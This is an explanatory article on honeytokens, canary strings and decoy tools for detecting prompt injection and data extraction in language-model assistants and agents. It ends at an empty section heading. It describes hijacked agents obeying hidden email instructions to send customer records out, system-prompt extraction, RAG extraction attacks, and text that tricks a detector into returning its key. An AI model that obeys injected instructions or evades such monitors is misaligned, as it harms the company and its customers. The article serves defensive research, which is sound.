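# Honeytokens and canary data for catching data extraction and prompt injection in language-model systems

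## What honeytokens are and where language-model systems leak

A honeytoken is false data that a defender plants so that its use or appearance signals an intrusion. It can be an invented patient in a hospital database, a login for a server nobody uses, or a cloud key that grants no access. Because no legitimate task requires the item, the defender does not have to judge whether a particular use of it looks suspicious, which is the hard part of most intrusion detection. Language models have created new places to use honeytokens, because connecting a model to a company's customer files, mail and databases gives outsiders new ways to copy data, and the copying often looks like ordinary conversation.

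### From a mailing list to free token services

The word "honeytoken" dates from 21 February 2003. Lance Spitzner, who worked at Sun Microsystems and ran the volunteer Honeynet Project, had been recommending honeypots, decoy computers that nobody has a reason to touch, on a mailing list about intrusion detection. He argued that an ordinary detection system might raise 5,000 alerts a day, while a honeypot in the same network might raise five or ten, most of them worth acting on. Augusto Paes de Barros replied on the same list that accounts and documents could serve as bait too, and he called them honeytokens, "information that shouldn't be flowing over the network". In *HoneyTokens*, Spitzner (2003) forwarded the message to a second list, devoted to honeypots, and he later said the term originated there. Spitzner's reply to Paes de Barros (2003) already contained a working design, in which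 a network monitor looks for a long random tracking number placed inside a document with a tempting title such as "payroll".

Honeytokens were in use before they had a name. Map-makers put fake towns on their maps to catch rivals who copied them. In computing, *A New Way to Catch a Hacker* (Thompson, 2003) traces the practice to 1986, when Clifford Stoll, a programmer at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, hid files about a fictitious defence organisation on his server. Intruders downloaded them, someone then wrote to Stoll about the organisation, and investigators followed the trail to East German and Soviet intelligence.

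In a fuller account published that July, Spitzner defined a honeytoken as a honeypot that is not a computer, a resource "whose value lies in the unauthorized use of that resource" (Symantec, 2003). His standard example is a medical record for a patient called John F. Kennedy. A hospital may have hundreds of authorised users and millions of records, and rules about who may open which record soon become unmanageable. No patient of that name exists, so any employee who opens the record is probably browsing out of curiosity. Spitzner cautioned that someone who opens a bait file may be a thief or merely a confused employee, and the defender needs other evidence to tell which.

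For about a decade, anyone who wanted honeytokens had to build them. In 2015 the security company Thinkst opened a free service that produces them on request. Thinkst's *Canarytokens.org* explains that the service generates a unique web address or host name, which the user hides in an email, a document or a folder, with a note recording where it went. When any computer requests the address or looks up the name, the service emails the user. A honeytoken that reports its own use in this way is called a live token. Thinkst's *Canarytokens' new member* (2017) announced keys for Amazon's cloud, which look real but give no access, according to Krebs on Security (2023). Thinkst's *Introducing the AWS Infrastructure Canarytoken* (2025) added decoy cloud infrastructure and cited a breach at the software company Grafana that one of Thinkst's tokens had exposed. Tracebit now offers honeytokens too.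 Its *Using deception to catch Shai-Hulud* announced a free edition with decoy session tokens, login keys and browser cookies, and SecurityBrief UK also lists "LLM canaries" for AI-related workflows among Tracebit's decoys.

A live token, such as a document that sends an alert when someone opens it, can't send that alert from a machine with no network connection. Landsborough, Rowe and colleagues note this weakness in their survey of deceptive defences (*WiP*, 2024). A fake customer record sends no alert and so needs no connection, but someone has to notice when it appears.

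### What a honeytoken is not

Spitzner's definition makes every honeytoken a kind of honeypot. Microsoft follows common usage and separates the two. A honeypot is a whole interactive system that poses as a vulnerable server, while a honeytoken is a single item inside a database, file share or identity system. An attacker has to enter a honeypot, but can carry a honeytoken away with the stolen data.

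Much of the remaining confusion comes from the word "canary", which security engineers and machine-learning researchers both borrowed from coal mining. A stack canary is a value that a program keeps in memory next to the address a function will return to. The program checks the value before the function returns and stops if it has changed, because a change means that something has overwritten that part of memory. A stack canary therefore reveals a problem when its value changes, whereas a honeytoken does so when it appears unchanged somewhere it should not be.

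Researchers who study memorisation use a different kind of canary. They insert a random sequence, such as an invented account number, into a model's training text a known number of times. After training, they measure how much more probable the model makes that sequence than similar sequences that were not in the text. This measures memorisation in the model and does not require an intruder.

A benchmark canary string is a fixed, published string that the makers of a language-model test put in all the test's files. They ask developers to leave any document containing it out of their training text, so that models do not learn the answers in advance. The string has to be public to work, whereas most honeytokens are useless once the attacker knows them. Below, "canary string" on its own means a random string that a defender places in a prompt or document, and whose appearance in an output shows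 that the text was copied.

### The case of the retired password

Suppose a company changes the password to its file server, leaves the old one in a configuration file, and logs every attempt to use it. The definition describes honeytokens as false data, but this password was genuine for years, unlike a honeyword, which is a decoy password stored beside a user's real one and false from the start.

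The early literature had trouble with a nearly identical case. In *Honeypot, Honeynet, Honeytoken*, Pouget, Dacier and Debar (2003) discuss one of Spitzner's examples, an old server that the company no longer uses but still monitors. It is a honeypot by Spitzner's definition, although they note that, according to his commentary, a resource has little or no value if nobody ever attacks it. They also tried a definition by the Swiss engineer Reto Baumann, which requires a honeypot to imitate a real target, but they could not settle the case that way because the server is real and imitates nothing. Their own definition requires an environment with deliberately introduced vulnerabilities, and their examples extend this to a firewall that logs refused connections. By that standard, a monitored password that no longer works would presumably qualify too.

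Practitioners favour old, genuine material. Metcalf (2020), in *The Art of the Honeypot Account*, advises defenders to convert a disused real account, because an account created last month looks like bait, while one that is 10 or 15 years old usually passes as real. Microsoft's security software relies on the same dormancy, raising an alert at any login to an account that the defender has tagged as a honeytoken.

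A retired password can therefore count as a honeytoken, because it looks as if it still opens something but doesn't. It counts only if nothing legitimate still uses it. A forgotten backup script that tries the old password every night is legitimate activity, so it will set off a false alarm every night. The password must also no longer work. Metcalf recommends against leaving valid credentials for a highly privileged account as bait, since any gap in the protection around the account could give the attacker the whole network. Somebody also has to monitor attempts to use the password, or it won't help catch an attacker.

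### Four places to steal from

Spitzner thought honeytokens were most useful against insiders, because outsiders rarely reach the files. A language-model assistant weakens that distinction because it takes questions from outsiders but has an insider's access.

Suppose a company's assistant draws on 10,000 customer records to answer questions from support staff and, through the website, from the public. Fifty of those records are honeytokens, decoy entries for customers who do not exist. Each has a plausible name and order history, and an email address that the company controls. No real order, invoice or complaint will ever concern these people, so nobody has a reason to ask about any of them by name.

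Data can leave this system from four places. One is the system prompt, the text that the company puts before every conversation to tell the model how to behave. It may contain discount rules, internal names or a password left there by mistake. The model receives this text with each question, so it can repeat the text in its answer.

The customer records are in a document store, and the assistant reaches them through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software searches the store for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt, and the model uses them to write its answer. Anyone who can steer the search can therefore extract records, even if the model never learned them in training.

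Text can also leak from a model's training data, because a model can reproduce some passages word for word. If the company trains its model further on old support conversations, the model may later reveal a customer's address to a stranger. The model does this without searching the store, so the database logs contain no record of the leak.

The last place data can leak from is anything an agent can access. An agent is a language model that uses tools to do things such as send mail or query a database. If the company's assistant can read shared folders and send messages, anyone who gains control of it can get the files in those folders, including any keys stored there. The leak may never appear in a chat window, because the agent can mail the data out.

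Attackers reach these places in two main ways, often together. One is an extraction attack, a set of queries that makes a system reveal its instructions, stored documents or training text. For example, a visitor to the website might ask for the customers in one town, then the next, until they had covered the country. Each question looks harmless, but the combined answers make up the customer list.

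Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, with no reliable barrier between them. In direct injection, the attacker types the text to the model, for example telling an assistant to ignore its refund rules and approve a refund. In indirect injection, the attacker hides the text in material the model will read later. A customer's email might contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the customer list to an outside address. When an employee asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail, the assistant also reads the hidden instruction and may follow it if it has a mail tool. The attacker needs no direct access to the company's systems.

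### What fifty invented customers can reveal

How much the decoy records catch depends first on how much the attacker takes. Someone who copies all 10,000 records takes all 50 decoys. If an attacker takes 500 records at random, the chance that at least one is a decoy is about 92%; for 100 records it is about 40%, and for 20 it is roughly 10%, so small thefts will usually go undetected. The chance of missing every decoy is close to (1 − *n*/10,000)^50 for *n* records taken. Landsborough and colleagues describe an experiment with a much higher share of decoys, in which students played bankers who could earn more by diverting loan applicants to a private lender. When fake applications made up 20% of the list, they exposed all the diverted loans. A company could hardly make a fifth of its customer records fake, but it doesn't need that many to detect bulk theft.

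The simplest use of decoys is to detect whether data has leaked at all. In *Honeytokens and detection*, Spitzner (2003) proposed bogus social security and card numbers for this purpose, after thefts of large databases that their owners had not noticed for days, weeks or months. If the numbers cross the network, someone has probably taken the database. Detecting reads inside the database is harder. Thinkst found that Microsoft's database server had no built-in way to trigger an action when someone read a planted row, so Thinkst had to build a workaround. Paes de Barros (2003) had already pointed out that any ordinary program that requests a whole table will set off the alarm. The company assistant has both problems. An honest question about all customers in Leeds may well fetch an invented one. A decoy's name in an answer to a member of staff is therefore weak evidence of a leak, but it is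 much stronger evidence in a message to an unknown address.

The company may also want to know which copy of its data leaked. Suppose it keeps one copy of the records for the assistant and gives another to a contractor who sends out its catalogues. If each invented customer has a different email address in each copy, the address that starts to receive mail identifies the copy that leaked. Such a difference between copies is called a fingerprint, and intelligence services know the technique as the canary trap. Spitzner's account for Symantec describes an early version, in which each executive's mailbox contains a different false login. The login that someone tries shows whose mail the intruder has been reading.

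It is usually hardest to establish where the data went, because the evidence is in somebody else's system. The defender has to wait for resurfacing, the reappearance of planted data outside the system where it was planted. Pete Herzog, who directed a security institute, told Thompson that he put memos with distinctive typing errors into private databases and then searched company networks for the errors, which often led him to hoards of illicit material. Herzog (2003) also wanted honeytokens that every company's detection system would recognise, so that one firm's alarm could reveal data stolen from another. Paes de Barros objected that a honeytoken everyone knows is little use, and wanted each company to invent its own. The invented customers' mailboxes partly avoid this dilemma, because only the company knows that these people do not exist, and whoever bought the list may still write to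 them.

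## Canary strings in prompts and retrieved documents

Mail to an invented customer may reveal a theft weeks after it happened. A company can sometimes detect theft through its assistant sooner, because the assistant's answers pass through the company's software before reaching the user. If the system prompt contains a random string that no legitimate answer would include, a program can search each answer for it and hold back any that contain it. The company can also instruct a model to repeat a string, and treat a missing string as a sign that the model has followed somebody else's instructions. Both checks take only a few lines of code, but the simple versions have serious gaps.

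### A string that no answer should contain

Rebuff and Vigil, two open-source toolkits for detecting prompt injection, can both search a model's answers for a forbidden string. Pienaar and Anver's *Rebuff* calls this string a canary word and defines it as one that "should never appear in the output". The software generates eight random characters and places them, between marker symbols, at the front of the prompt. The application then passes each answer to a function that looks for those characters. If the function finds them, Rebuff saves the user's message in a database of known attacks so that it can recognise similar messages later. Vigil's *Security scanner for LLM prompts* documents much the same procedure with 16 characters. Vigil generates a new string for every conversation, so a leaked string doesn't help an attacker in later ones.

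A model is very unlikely to produce such a string by chance, since even eight hexadecimal characters allow about four billion combinations. Finding the string doesn't block anything by itself. Rebuff's sample code prints a warning and leaves the developer to decide whether to withhold the answer, end the conversation or just log it.

Pienaar and Anver demonstrate the check on an assistant that turns questions into database queries. The user asks for a value equal to the token that appears earlier in the prompt. In the version shown in the documentation for LangChain, a framework for building such assistants, the token appears in the finished query. The attack is odd because the user asks for the token itself, which someone who wants a company's discount rules has no reason to do.

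### How the default checks missed 11,000 leaks

Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, tested the check against messages that ask a model for its system prompt. They built an assistant on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo that could list documents, read them and answer questions about them. The messages used five known techniques, alone and in combination, which gave 11 classes of attack. They kept only messages that reliably worked on their assistant, 1,000 in each class, and added 1,000 ordinary requests. All 11,000 attacks caused a leak, so a perfect check would have raised 11,000 alarms.

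Vigil's default check raised no alerts. Rebuff's check caught about 1% of the attacks in four classes and 0%, to the nearest percentage point, in the other seven.

The model had revealed its instructions but left out the string. Gakh and Bahsi suppose that it did not treat the string, a meaningless code in front of the instructions, as part of what the attacker had asked for. Vigil's marker symbols probably made the omission more likely, because they resemble the marks that programmers put around comments. When Gakh and Bahsi put the string between two sentences of the prompt instead, Vigil still caught nothing and Rebuff caught only a few leaks.

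Giving the string a meaning improved detection. Gakh and Bahsi added a line to the end of the system prompt telling the model that it had a secret and should include it only when someone asked for its instructions. Because the string was part of an instruction, a model that recited its instructions was more likely to recite the string too. The redesigned check in Rebuff caught between 41% and 94% of the leaks, depending on the class, and 72% on average. It missed about 3,100 leaks and did worst on the simplest attacks, in which the user just asks for the prompt.

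The redesign also causes false alarms. Gakh and Bahsi give no separate rate for it, but a minimum can be calculated from their other figures. Rebuff, which raises an alarm if any of its four detectors does, flagged 3.4% of the ordinary requests. Two of the other detectors together account for at most 2.8%, and the third flagged none, so the canary string must have caused false alarms on at least 0.6% of requests. A language model reads the string with every question and can repeat it without any attacker prompting it to. Canari, a software package that plants decoy tokens in prompts and document stores, is advertised as having "zero false positives" because its tokens exist nowhere legitimate, but that reasoning holds for a decoy login and not for a string the model reads.

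A trained classifier in Vigil, which checks the user's message before the model answers, caught 98.6% of the same attacks but also flagged 5% of ordinary requests. It catches more attacks than the canary string does, but its alarm shows only that a message resembles known attacks, while a canary string in an answer proves that text from the prompt has leaked.

All these detection rates come from one old model. Gakh and Bahsi sent the same attacks to two newer ones, and about 2% succeeded against GPT-4o and 19% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It is unclear whether today's models would include the string when they leak their prompts. A company can test its own assistant by extracting the system prompt in a dozen ways and looking for the string in the results. The software directory AppSec Santa lists Rebuff as archived since May 2025, but newer libraries such as Pytector offer the same check.

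### A string that the model must repeat

Many prompt injections don't leak the system prompt, so a canary string inside it won't expose them. For example, hidden text in an email can make the assistant forward the customer list without revealing any of the prompt. Fake tools and credentials can expose some of these attacks once the assistant uses them, and a required string can expose them earlier.

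Vigil has an option that tells the model to include the string in every answer, for detecting what its documentation calls goal hijacking. An answer without the string suggests that the model has dropped the company's instructions in favour of someone else's. Known-answer detection applies the same idea to a separate model, before the assistant has read anything. When an email arrives, software generates a random key, typically seven letters long. It sends a detection model an instruction to repeat the key once and ignore the text that follows, and then it appends the email. If the email contains only ordinary text, the model should return the key. If the email contains a command, the model may follow that instead, and the key will be missing. The rule is

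*x* is contaminated if *k* ∉ *g*(*s* ‖ *x*), and clean otherwise,

where *x* is the email, *k* is the key, *s* is the instruction containing the key, ‖ joins two texts, and *g* gives the detection model's answer. The detection model's weakness for injected commands is what makes it useful as a detector.

*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) compared the detectors then available and found that telling the assistant to repeat a key was the most effective. This method missed attacks that misled the assistant without overriding that instruction. In *DataSentinel*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) measured false alarms on up to 10% of clean texts for some tasks, and misses on up to 21% of computer-optimised attacks.

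Liu and colleagues' remedy was to make the detection model even easier to mislead by training it in alternating steps. In one step, an algorithm searched for injected text that would mislead the assistant but leave the key in the detector's answer. In the next, training adjusted the detector to omit the key when it read such text but still return it for clean text. They tested the result on 35,700 contaminated texts from nine kinds of attack. False alarms fell almost to zero, and the miss rate never exceeded 7%. They acknowledge that the method is weaker when the attacker wants the assistant to do its usual job but get it wrong, such as making a spam filter let spam through. The injected text may then contain no foreign command for the detector to follow.

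Liu and colleagues also tested three attacks designed to evade the detector, and it held up well. They assumed that a real attacker could not know the key, which is reasonable for a random string. But *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) showed that the attacker doesn't need to know it. The detection model receives the key and the untrusted text in one prompt, so the text can lead the model to return the key. The software then accepts the text as clean, and the text goes on to mislead the assistant.

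The total chance of a miss is therefore

*P*(miss) = ε₁ + ε₂,

where ε₁ is the chance that the detector follows the company's instruction despite the injected command, and ε₂ is the chance that it follows the command and the command yields the key. Liu and colleagues' training lowers ε₁ by making the detector more obedient to injected commands, which raises ε₂. In Choudhary and colleagues' tests, the trained detector caught fewer than 13% of the attacks for six of the seven tasks they injected, and in the worst case about 1.5%. It did better on summarising, the task used in its training, but even there it caught only 53.5%. Up to 88% of attacks passed the detector and also made the assistant do what the attacker wanted. On older attacks the trained detector was only about one percentage point better than the same model without the training.

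Choudhary and colleagues doubt that training the detector on this new attack as well would help for long, because an attacker can word the same trick in countless ways, and the training would have to make the model follow injected commands in general but ignore the ones that yield the key. Vigil's required string presumably has the same weakness, since the model that has to repeat it also reads the attacker's text.

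### Random strings inside retrieved passages

A document store is harder to protect than a system prompt, because honest answers use the same passages that a thief wants. Software that compares answers with the passages by meaning will therefore find a close match in both cases. Comparing the wording fails if the attacker has the model disguise its output. In *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead mark the passages with text that an honest answer doesn't need. Their system, CanaryRAG, combines a forbidden string with a required one.

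CanaryRAG inserts random strings at the beginnings of sentences in the retrieved passages, just before the software puts them in the prompt. The stored documents do not change, so the company does not have to rebuild its search index. The strings are irrelevant to a customer's question about whether an order has shipped, so the customer gets an answer without them. Someone who gets the assistant to recite the passages will probably get the strings too. Xie and colleagues compared several positions and found that strings at the start of sentences caught 94.1% of attacks by people who knew of the defence, against 88.4% for strings placed only between passages. Strings at the end of sentences did almost as well, but by the time one appears the user may already have the whole sentence.

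The software must then find a string in an answer that the model is still writing. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and one random string may take up several of them. CanaryRAG collects the tokens in consecutive buffers *B*₁, *B*₂ and so on, each long enough to hold the longest string, and joins every buffer to the one before it:

*W*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *B*ᵢ

*E*(*W*ᵢ) = 1 if *W*ᵢ contains any of the strings, and 0 otherwise.

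It sends *B*ᵢ₋₁ to the user only if *E*(*W*ᵢ) = 0, and otherwise it stops the answer. Suppose a string takes eight tokens and a buffer holds ten. If three of the eight fall at the end of *B*₄ and five at the start of *B*₅, neither buffer contains the whole string, but *W*₅ does. By then the user has received the first three buffers and gets nothing more.

An attacker who knows about the strings can try to make the model omit or disguise them. To catch this, CanaryRAG runs a second query at the same time. It gives a smaller model the user's message, an instruction to reproduce the source text, and one of the retrieved passages, chosen at random. The smaller model's answer should contain the strings, so CanaryRAG raises an alarm if it finds fewer than a set number of them, usually one less than the number of different strings in use. This is meant to work because a message that suppresses the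 strings in the real answer will tend to suppress them in the smaller model's answer too.

The test answer works like a stack canary, which is where Xie and colleagues got the name, and searching the real answer works like an ordinary honeytoken.

### What CanaryRAG stopped, and what it cost

Xie and colleagues tested three assistants, each with a different model and 500 passages drawn from medical conversations, Wikipedia and biomedical questions. They ran two automated attacks, Pirates and RAG-Thief, which use each answer to choose the next question. Each attack began with ten prompts on the right subject and could make up to 1,500 attempts. A passage counted as recovered if the output was close to the original in wording and meaning. The table gives the percentage of passages that each attack recovered.

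| Passages and attack | No defence | Summarising | RAGFort | CanaryRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Pirates | 97.4 | 76.0 | 50.2 | 1.6 |
| Medical, RAG-Thief | 73.4 | 65.4 | 37.8 | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia, Pirates | 78.4 | 67.0 | 42.4 | 5.4 |
| Wikipedia, RAG-Thief | 49.6 | 10.4 | 37.0 | 8.8 |
| Biomedical, Pirates | 71.0 | 43.0 | 53.8 | 0.4 |
| Biomedical, RAG-Thief | 63.4 | 29.4 | 38.0 | 0.2 |

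Summarising replaces the retrieved passages with shorter versions. RAGFort reorganises the search index and restricts how the model writes its answer. A fourth defence, which filters out less relevant passages, hardly helped. On average, CanaryRAG cut recovery to 4% of the undefended level, compared with 67% for summarising and 60% for RAGFort. Even in its worst result, the attacker recovered only 44 of 500 passages (8.8%). These figures assume the attacker can carry on after every alarm.

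CanaryRAG rarely raised false alarms, stopping between 0.08% and 0.15% of benign queries. At that rate, an assistant that handles 10,000 benign questions a day would cut off 8 to 15 legitimate answers. The remaining answers' scores barely changed on an automatic measure of similarity to human answers.

To avoid punishing a user for one mistake, Xie and colleagues suggest blocking people only after *k* alarms in their last *W* queries. If each honest query has a chance *p* of causing a false alarm, the chance of wrongly blocking someone is

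*P*(*X* ≥ *k*) = Σ C(*W*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)^(*W* − *i*), summed from *i* = *k* to *W*,

where *X* is the number of false alarms and C(*W*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* queries out of *W*. With *p* = 0.15%, 100 queries and a limit of three alarms, that comes to about one honest user in 2,000. The formula assumes that one false alarm makes another no more likely.

The extra query adds computation but little delay. Xie and colleagues found that the distributions of response times with and without CanaryRAG were nearly the same, because both queries run at the same time. CanaryRAG uses 1.9 times as much computation as an undefended system, compared with 3.25 times for RAGFort and 4.8 times for summarising.

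### Attackers who know about the strings

Xie and colleagues also measured how often CanaryRAG detected attacks on the medical assistant with and without the extra query. The query raised detection only from 98.2% to 99.2% against attackers who knew nothing of the defence, but it helped much more against those who knew about it. When these informed attackers tried to suppress the strings, searching the real answer alone caught 51.8% of attacks, and adding the extra query raised this to 94.1%. When they disguised the output, the extra query raised detection from 23.4% to 95.6%. In both cases, the attackers also worded their requests to disturb the extra query as little as possible.

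An attacker who makes 1,500 attempts, each with a 6% chance of escaping detection, will also set off many alarms. If the company blocks a user at the third alarm and the attempts are independent, the attacker can expect only about 0.2 undetected answers before the block. This protects an assistant that requires a login. On a public website, the attacker can usually come back as a new visitor and keep trying at the same odds.

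A more serious worry is that the extra query resembles known-answer detection, since in both a model must produce certain strings while reading the attacker's message in the same prompt. Choudhary and colleagues had already shown that one piece of text can get past a detector and also mislead the assistant. Xie and colleagues describe attacks that try to evade both queries by delaying the harmful request, but none of these adapts the method that defeated the earlier detector. An attacker would have to make the model produce the strings in one answer but not the other, which may be harder than making it return a single key. Until someone tries this, the 94% and 96% apply only to the kinds of evasion that Xie and colleagues tested.

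### Paraphrase, translation and honest quotation

An exact-match search can miss a leak if the model has reworded the text. A French translation of the discount rules could omit the random string and still give a competitor everything useful in them. Gakh and Bahsi considered comparing each answer with the system prompt itself, which would catch leaks that omit the string. But they point out that this also fails when the model transforms the text, for instance by reversing the order of the words, and that a defender can hardly anticipate every transformation.

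Xie and colleagues argue that paraphrasing is a poor way to steal a document store, because it loses detail and structure and the thief cannot tell a faithful summary from something the model has made up. This is a good argument for a novel or a technical manual, where a copy's value lies in the exact text, but a much weaker one for customer records. If a record shows that a woman in Leeds spent £400 on a drill in May, a competitor can use that fact in any wording or language.

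Xie and colleagues say they want to prevent large-scale copying and do not guarantee the privacy of any single fact. They would not count a passage as recovered if its facts came out in very different words, so the 4% figure is a poor guide to how many facts an attacker could collect. Their tests of disguised output included requests for paraphrase, but they report one detection rate for all the disguises together. The extra query also helps only if the attacker's message interferes with it. An ordinary question that happens to draw out a customer's address would probably raise no alarm, because the strings would appear in the test answer and not in the real one, as they do with an honest question.

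A decoy record, such as an invented customer, can survive a rewording that removes every random string, because translators leave most names and email addresses unchanged. A statistical watermark, a faint pattern in a document's choice of words, may also survive some rewording.

Honest users sometimes need the exact words. A customer may ask what the returns policy says, and if the assistant copies the sentence together with the string in front of it, the software will cut off a correct answer. Xie and colleagues reply that legitimate quotation mostly concerns public material, such as statutes, which needs no protection. The company could therefore leave strings out of its published policies, but it still needs them in unpublished contracts. A company lawyer who asks for the wording of a clause is making the same request as a thief, and her false alarms will not be independent. If she looks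 up ten clauses in a morning, she may set off ten alarms, and a limit of three would lock her out. The company could exempt her account from the check, but then anyone who took over the account could copy the contracts without setting off an alarm.

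## Fake tools and credentials that expose a hijacked agent

Searching an agent's answers for canary strings cannot catch data stolen through its email tool, so a defender has to check the agent's actions. One way is to give the agent a fake tool or password that no task requires and raise an alarm if the agent uses it.

Like other honeytokens, fake tools rely on the assumption that legitimate users won't touch them, but that assumption is less reliable here. A decoy login can sit on a server nobody visits, whereas an agent's model reads the list of available tools, including the fake ones, before it acts. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside tools, the model chooses a tool by reading plain-language descriptions, as *MCPThreatHive* (2026) explains. An agent that hasn't been hijacked could therefore pick a fake tool by mistake, and only testing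 can show how often.

### From a poisoned email to an alarm

Suppose the company's assistant can read mail, search customer records and send messages. The defender adds a honeytool called `export_all_user_data`, which always returns an error, and leaves a fake cloud key in a folder of notes. An email then arrives with a hidden instruction to send all the customer records to an outside address.

An employee asks a model to summarize her email. The model replies with a tool call, a short structured request that names a tool and supplies the values it needs. Software around the model runs the mail reader and adds the emails to the prompt, including one that contains a hidden instruction. If the model obeys that instruction, its next tool call will be unrelated to the summary. Monitoring software examines the call before running it.

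If the hijacked model calls the fake export tool, whose description closely matches the hidden instruction, the monitor alerts the company. If the model instead searches the real records and sends them with the real mail tool, the honeytool doesn't detect the theft. The monitor can still find the fake key if the agent has read the notes and put the key in the message. Otherwise the clearest warning sign is the recipient's address, which a company can check against an allowlist of approved recipients, though this is an ordinary access rule rather than bait.

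Niv Rabin, a software architect at the security company CyberArk, proposed fake tools in 2025, mainly to catch users who type attacks directly. In InfoQ's *How CyberArk Protects AI Agents with Instruction Detectors and History-Aware Validation* (2026), he describes tools that do nothing but have descriptions meant to attract suspicious requests, such as attempts to obtain the system prompt. He considers data from outside services the greater danger and uses a separate language model to check it for instructions. In *AgentShield* (2026), Rassul and Rashid note that Rabin did not test his fake tools against indirect injection, which they set out to do.

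### Three checks on every tool call

AgentShield gives the agent three honeytools: `export_all_user_data`, `exfiltrate_data_to_attacker_server` and `system_admin_console`. Rassul and Rashid chose blatant names so that an agent that has not been hijacked would not call one by accident. They also planted five fake credentials: a key for a software service, an administrator's password, database login details, an internal web address and the location of a login key. AgentShield searches every outgoing tool call for these credentials. An allowlist restricts bank transfers to known accounts, email to approved domains and web requests to approved addresses. Together the checks add less than 50 milliseconds to a tool call and need no second model.

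The tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, messaging, travel and office work. The agent gets a user task, such as sending Alice $50, and the attacker's text is in the data it reads while doing the task. Rassul and Rashid wrote 176 attack prompts in English, Arabic, Kurdish and a mixture of English and Kurdish, including requests for money, contact lists and passwords. They reserved 48 for attackers who knew something about the defence and ran the other 128 in all four environments, which gave 512 runs for each of four models.

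| Model | Runs with an alarm | Honeytool alarms | Allowlist alarms | Informed attacks that succeeded | Of these, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.6% | 15 | 120 | 43 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.5% | 59 | 127 | 0 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.8% | 0 | 105 | 17 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 25.8% | 8 | 106 | 24 | 2 |

The first three columns of figures come from the 512 ordinary runs. AgentShield raised alarms in only 25.8% to 36.5% of them because the models ignored most of the hidden instructions, and it has nothing to detect when an agent ignores an attack.

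AgentShield examines tool calls, so it does not have to interpret the language of the attack. This is an advantage over classifiers that read the text. A ProtectAI classifier that Rassul and Rashid tested flagged 97.5% of harmless Kurdish passages. AgentShield raised fewer alarms on Kurdish attacks than on English ones (34.4% against 45.3% on GPT-4o-mini), but this may only be because the model followed fewer of the Kurdish ones.

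### How many attacks succeeded?

Rassul and Rashid also calculated a detection rate for only the attacks in which the agent followed the attacker's instructions. AgentShield raised an alarm for 117 of 129 such attacks (90.7%) on GPT-4o-mini and for all 125 on GPT-5-mini. They did not calculate this rate for the two open models because too few attacks on them succeeded. By subtraction, about a third of the alarms on the two commercial models came from attacks that failed. These are not false alarms, since the agent was under attack.

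The counts of 129 and 125 conflict with another result in the same paper. Rassul and Rashid also compared AgentShield with spotlighting, a defence that puts markers around untrusted text, again using 512 runs per model. In that comparison, they report that with no defence, 10.0% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4o-mini, which is about 51 rather than 129, and none succeeded against GPT-5-mini, rather than 125.

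The two counts may use different definitions of success, one including any attempt to obey and the other only completed thefts. If so, the detection rates could be partly circular. An agent that tries to pay an unapproved account has both followed the attacker's instructions and broken the allowlist, so the successes and the alarms would largely be the same events. Rassul and Rashid do not reconcile the figures, and until they do, the 90.7% and 100% are weak evidence.

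### Bait caused few of the alarms

The allowlist raised 120 alarms on GPT-4o-mini, while the honeytools raised 15. Across all four models, the totals were 458 and 82. This would make sense if hijacked agents usually have a real tool that can do what the attacker wants. For example, an agent instructed to send money to a certain account would use the payment tool, and no fake tool would suit that task better.

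Rassul and Rashid's account of which check caught what is also inconsistent. They write that only the fake credentials raised alarms on Llama 3.3, but their table lists 105 allowlist alarms for that model, and elsewhere they say that the fake credentials never fired in the standard tests. They call honeytools the main signal on GPT-5-mini, although the table lists more than twice as many allowlist alarms as honeytool alarms. On GPT-4o-mini, an alarm rate of 35.6% means about 182 runs with an alarm, but the honeytools and allowlist together account for at most 135. The finding that the allowlist mattered most is probably still reliable, because it holds for every model in the table, but the exact share of alarms due to bait is not reliable.

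The fake credentials did not fire because AgentDojo's agents never open the files where such things would be. When Rassul and Rashid ran separate attacks aimed at stealing credentials, the fake ones did raise alarms. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, give a simple estimate for a case in which the model can see *m* real credentials and *k* fake ones, and an attacker who cannot tell them apart takes one at random:

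*P*(detection) = *k*/(*m* + *k*) × (1 − *β*),

where *β* is the chance that the monitor misses a fake credential in the output. With one real key, five fake ones and a perfect monitor, that comes to 83%. The estimate fails if something in the prompt shows which key opens the database, because the attacker will then ask for that one. An attacker who asks for every key in sight takes the bait as well, so fake credentials should work best against indiscriminate theft.

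Rare honeytool alarms can still help train another detector, because they mark runs as attacks without anyone having to read them. Rassul and Rashid trained a classifier on 30 features of the agent's behaviour, such as how many tools it called and whether it gathered data before sending anything. On runs not used in training, the classifier caught 99.1% of the attacks, with no false alarms in 525 harmless runs. But every attack in that test had already touched a trap, so the result does not show whether the classifier would catch an attack that avoided every trap.

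### No false alarms in 485 runs

Rassul and Rashid measured false alarms by having GPT-4o-mini carry out all 97 of AgentDojo's user tasks five times with no attack present. AgentShield raised no alarm in the 485 runs, which puts the true false-alarm rate below 0.79% with 95% confidence. That limit assumes the runs are independent. If a task tends to turn out the same way each time, there are effectively only 97 tests, and the limit rises to 3.8%. Rassul and Rashid did not repeat the test on the other three models.

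The test is stronger evidence for the honeytools than for the allowlist. An agent that hasn't been hijacked would have no more use for a tool called `exfiltrate_data_to_attacker_server` in a real company than in a simulation. An allowlist is easy to complete when there are 97 fixed tasks and the defender knows every legitimate recipient. Real companies take on new suppliers, and the first payment to each one will set off a false alarm unless somebody has updated the list.

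A looser allowlist can instead let attacks through. Rassul and Rashid acknowledge that an attack passes every check if it uses a real tool and an approved recipient. AgentShield approves email recipients by domain, so a company with customers on Gmail would have to approve Gmail, where anyone can open an account.

### Attackers who knew about the traps

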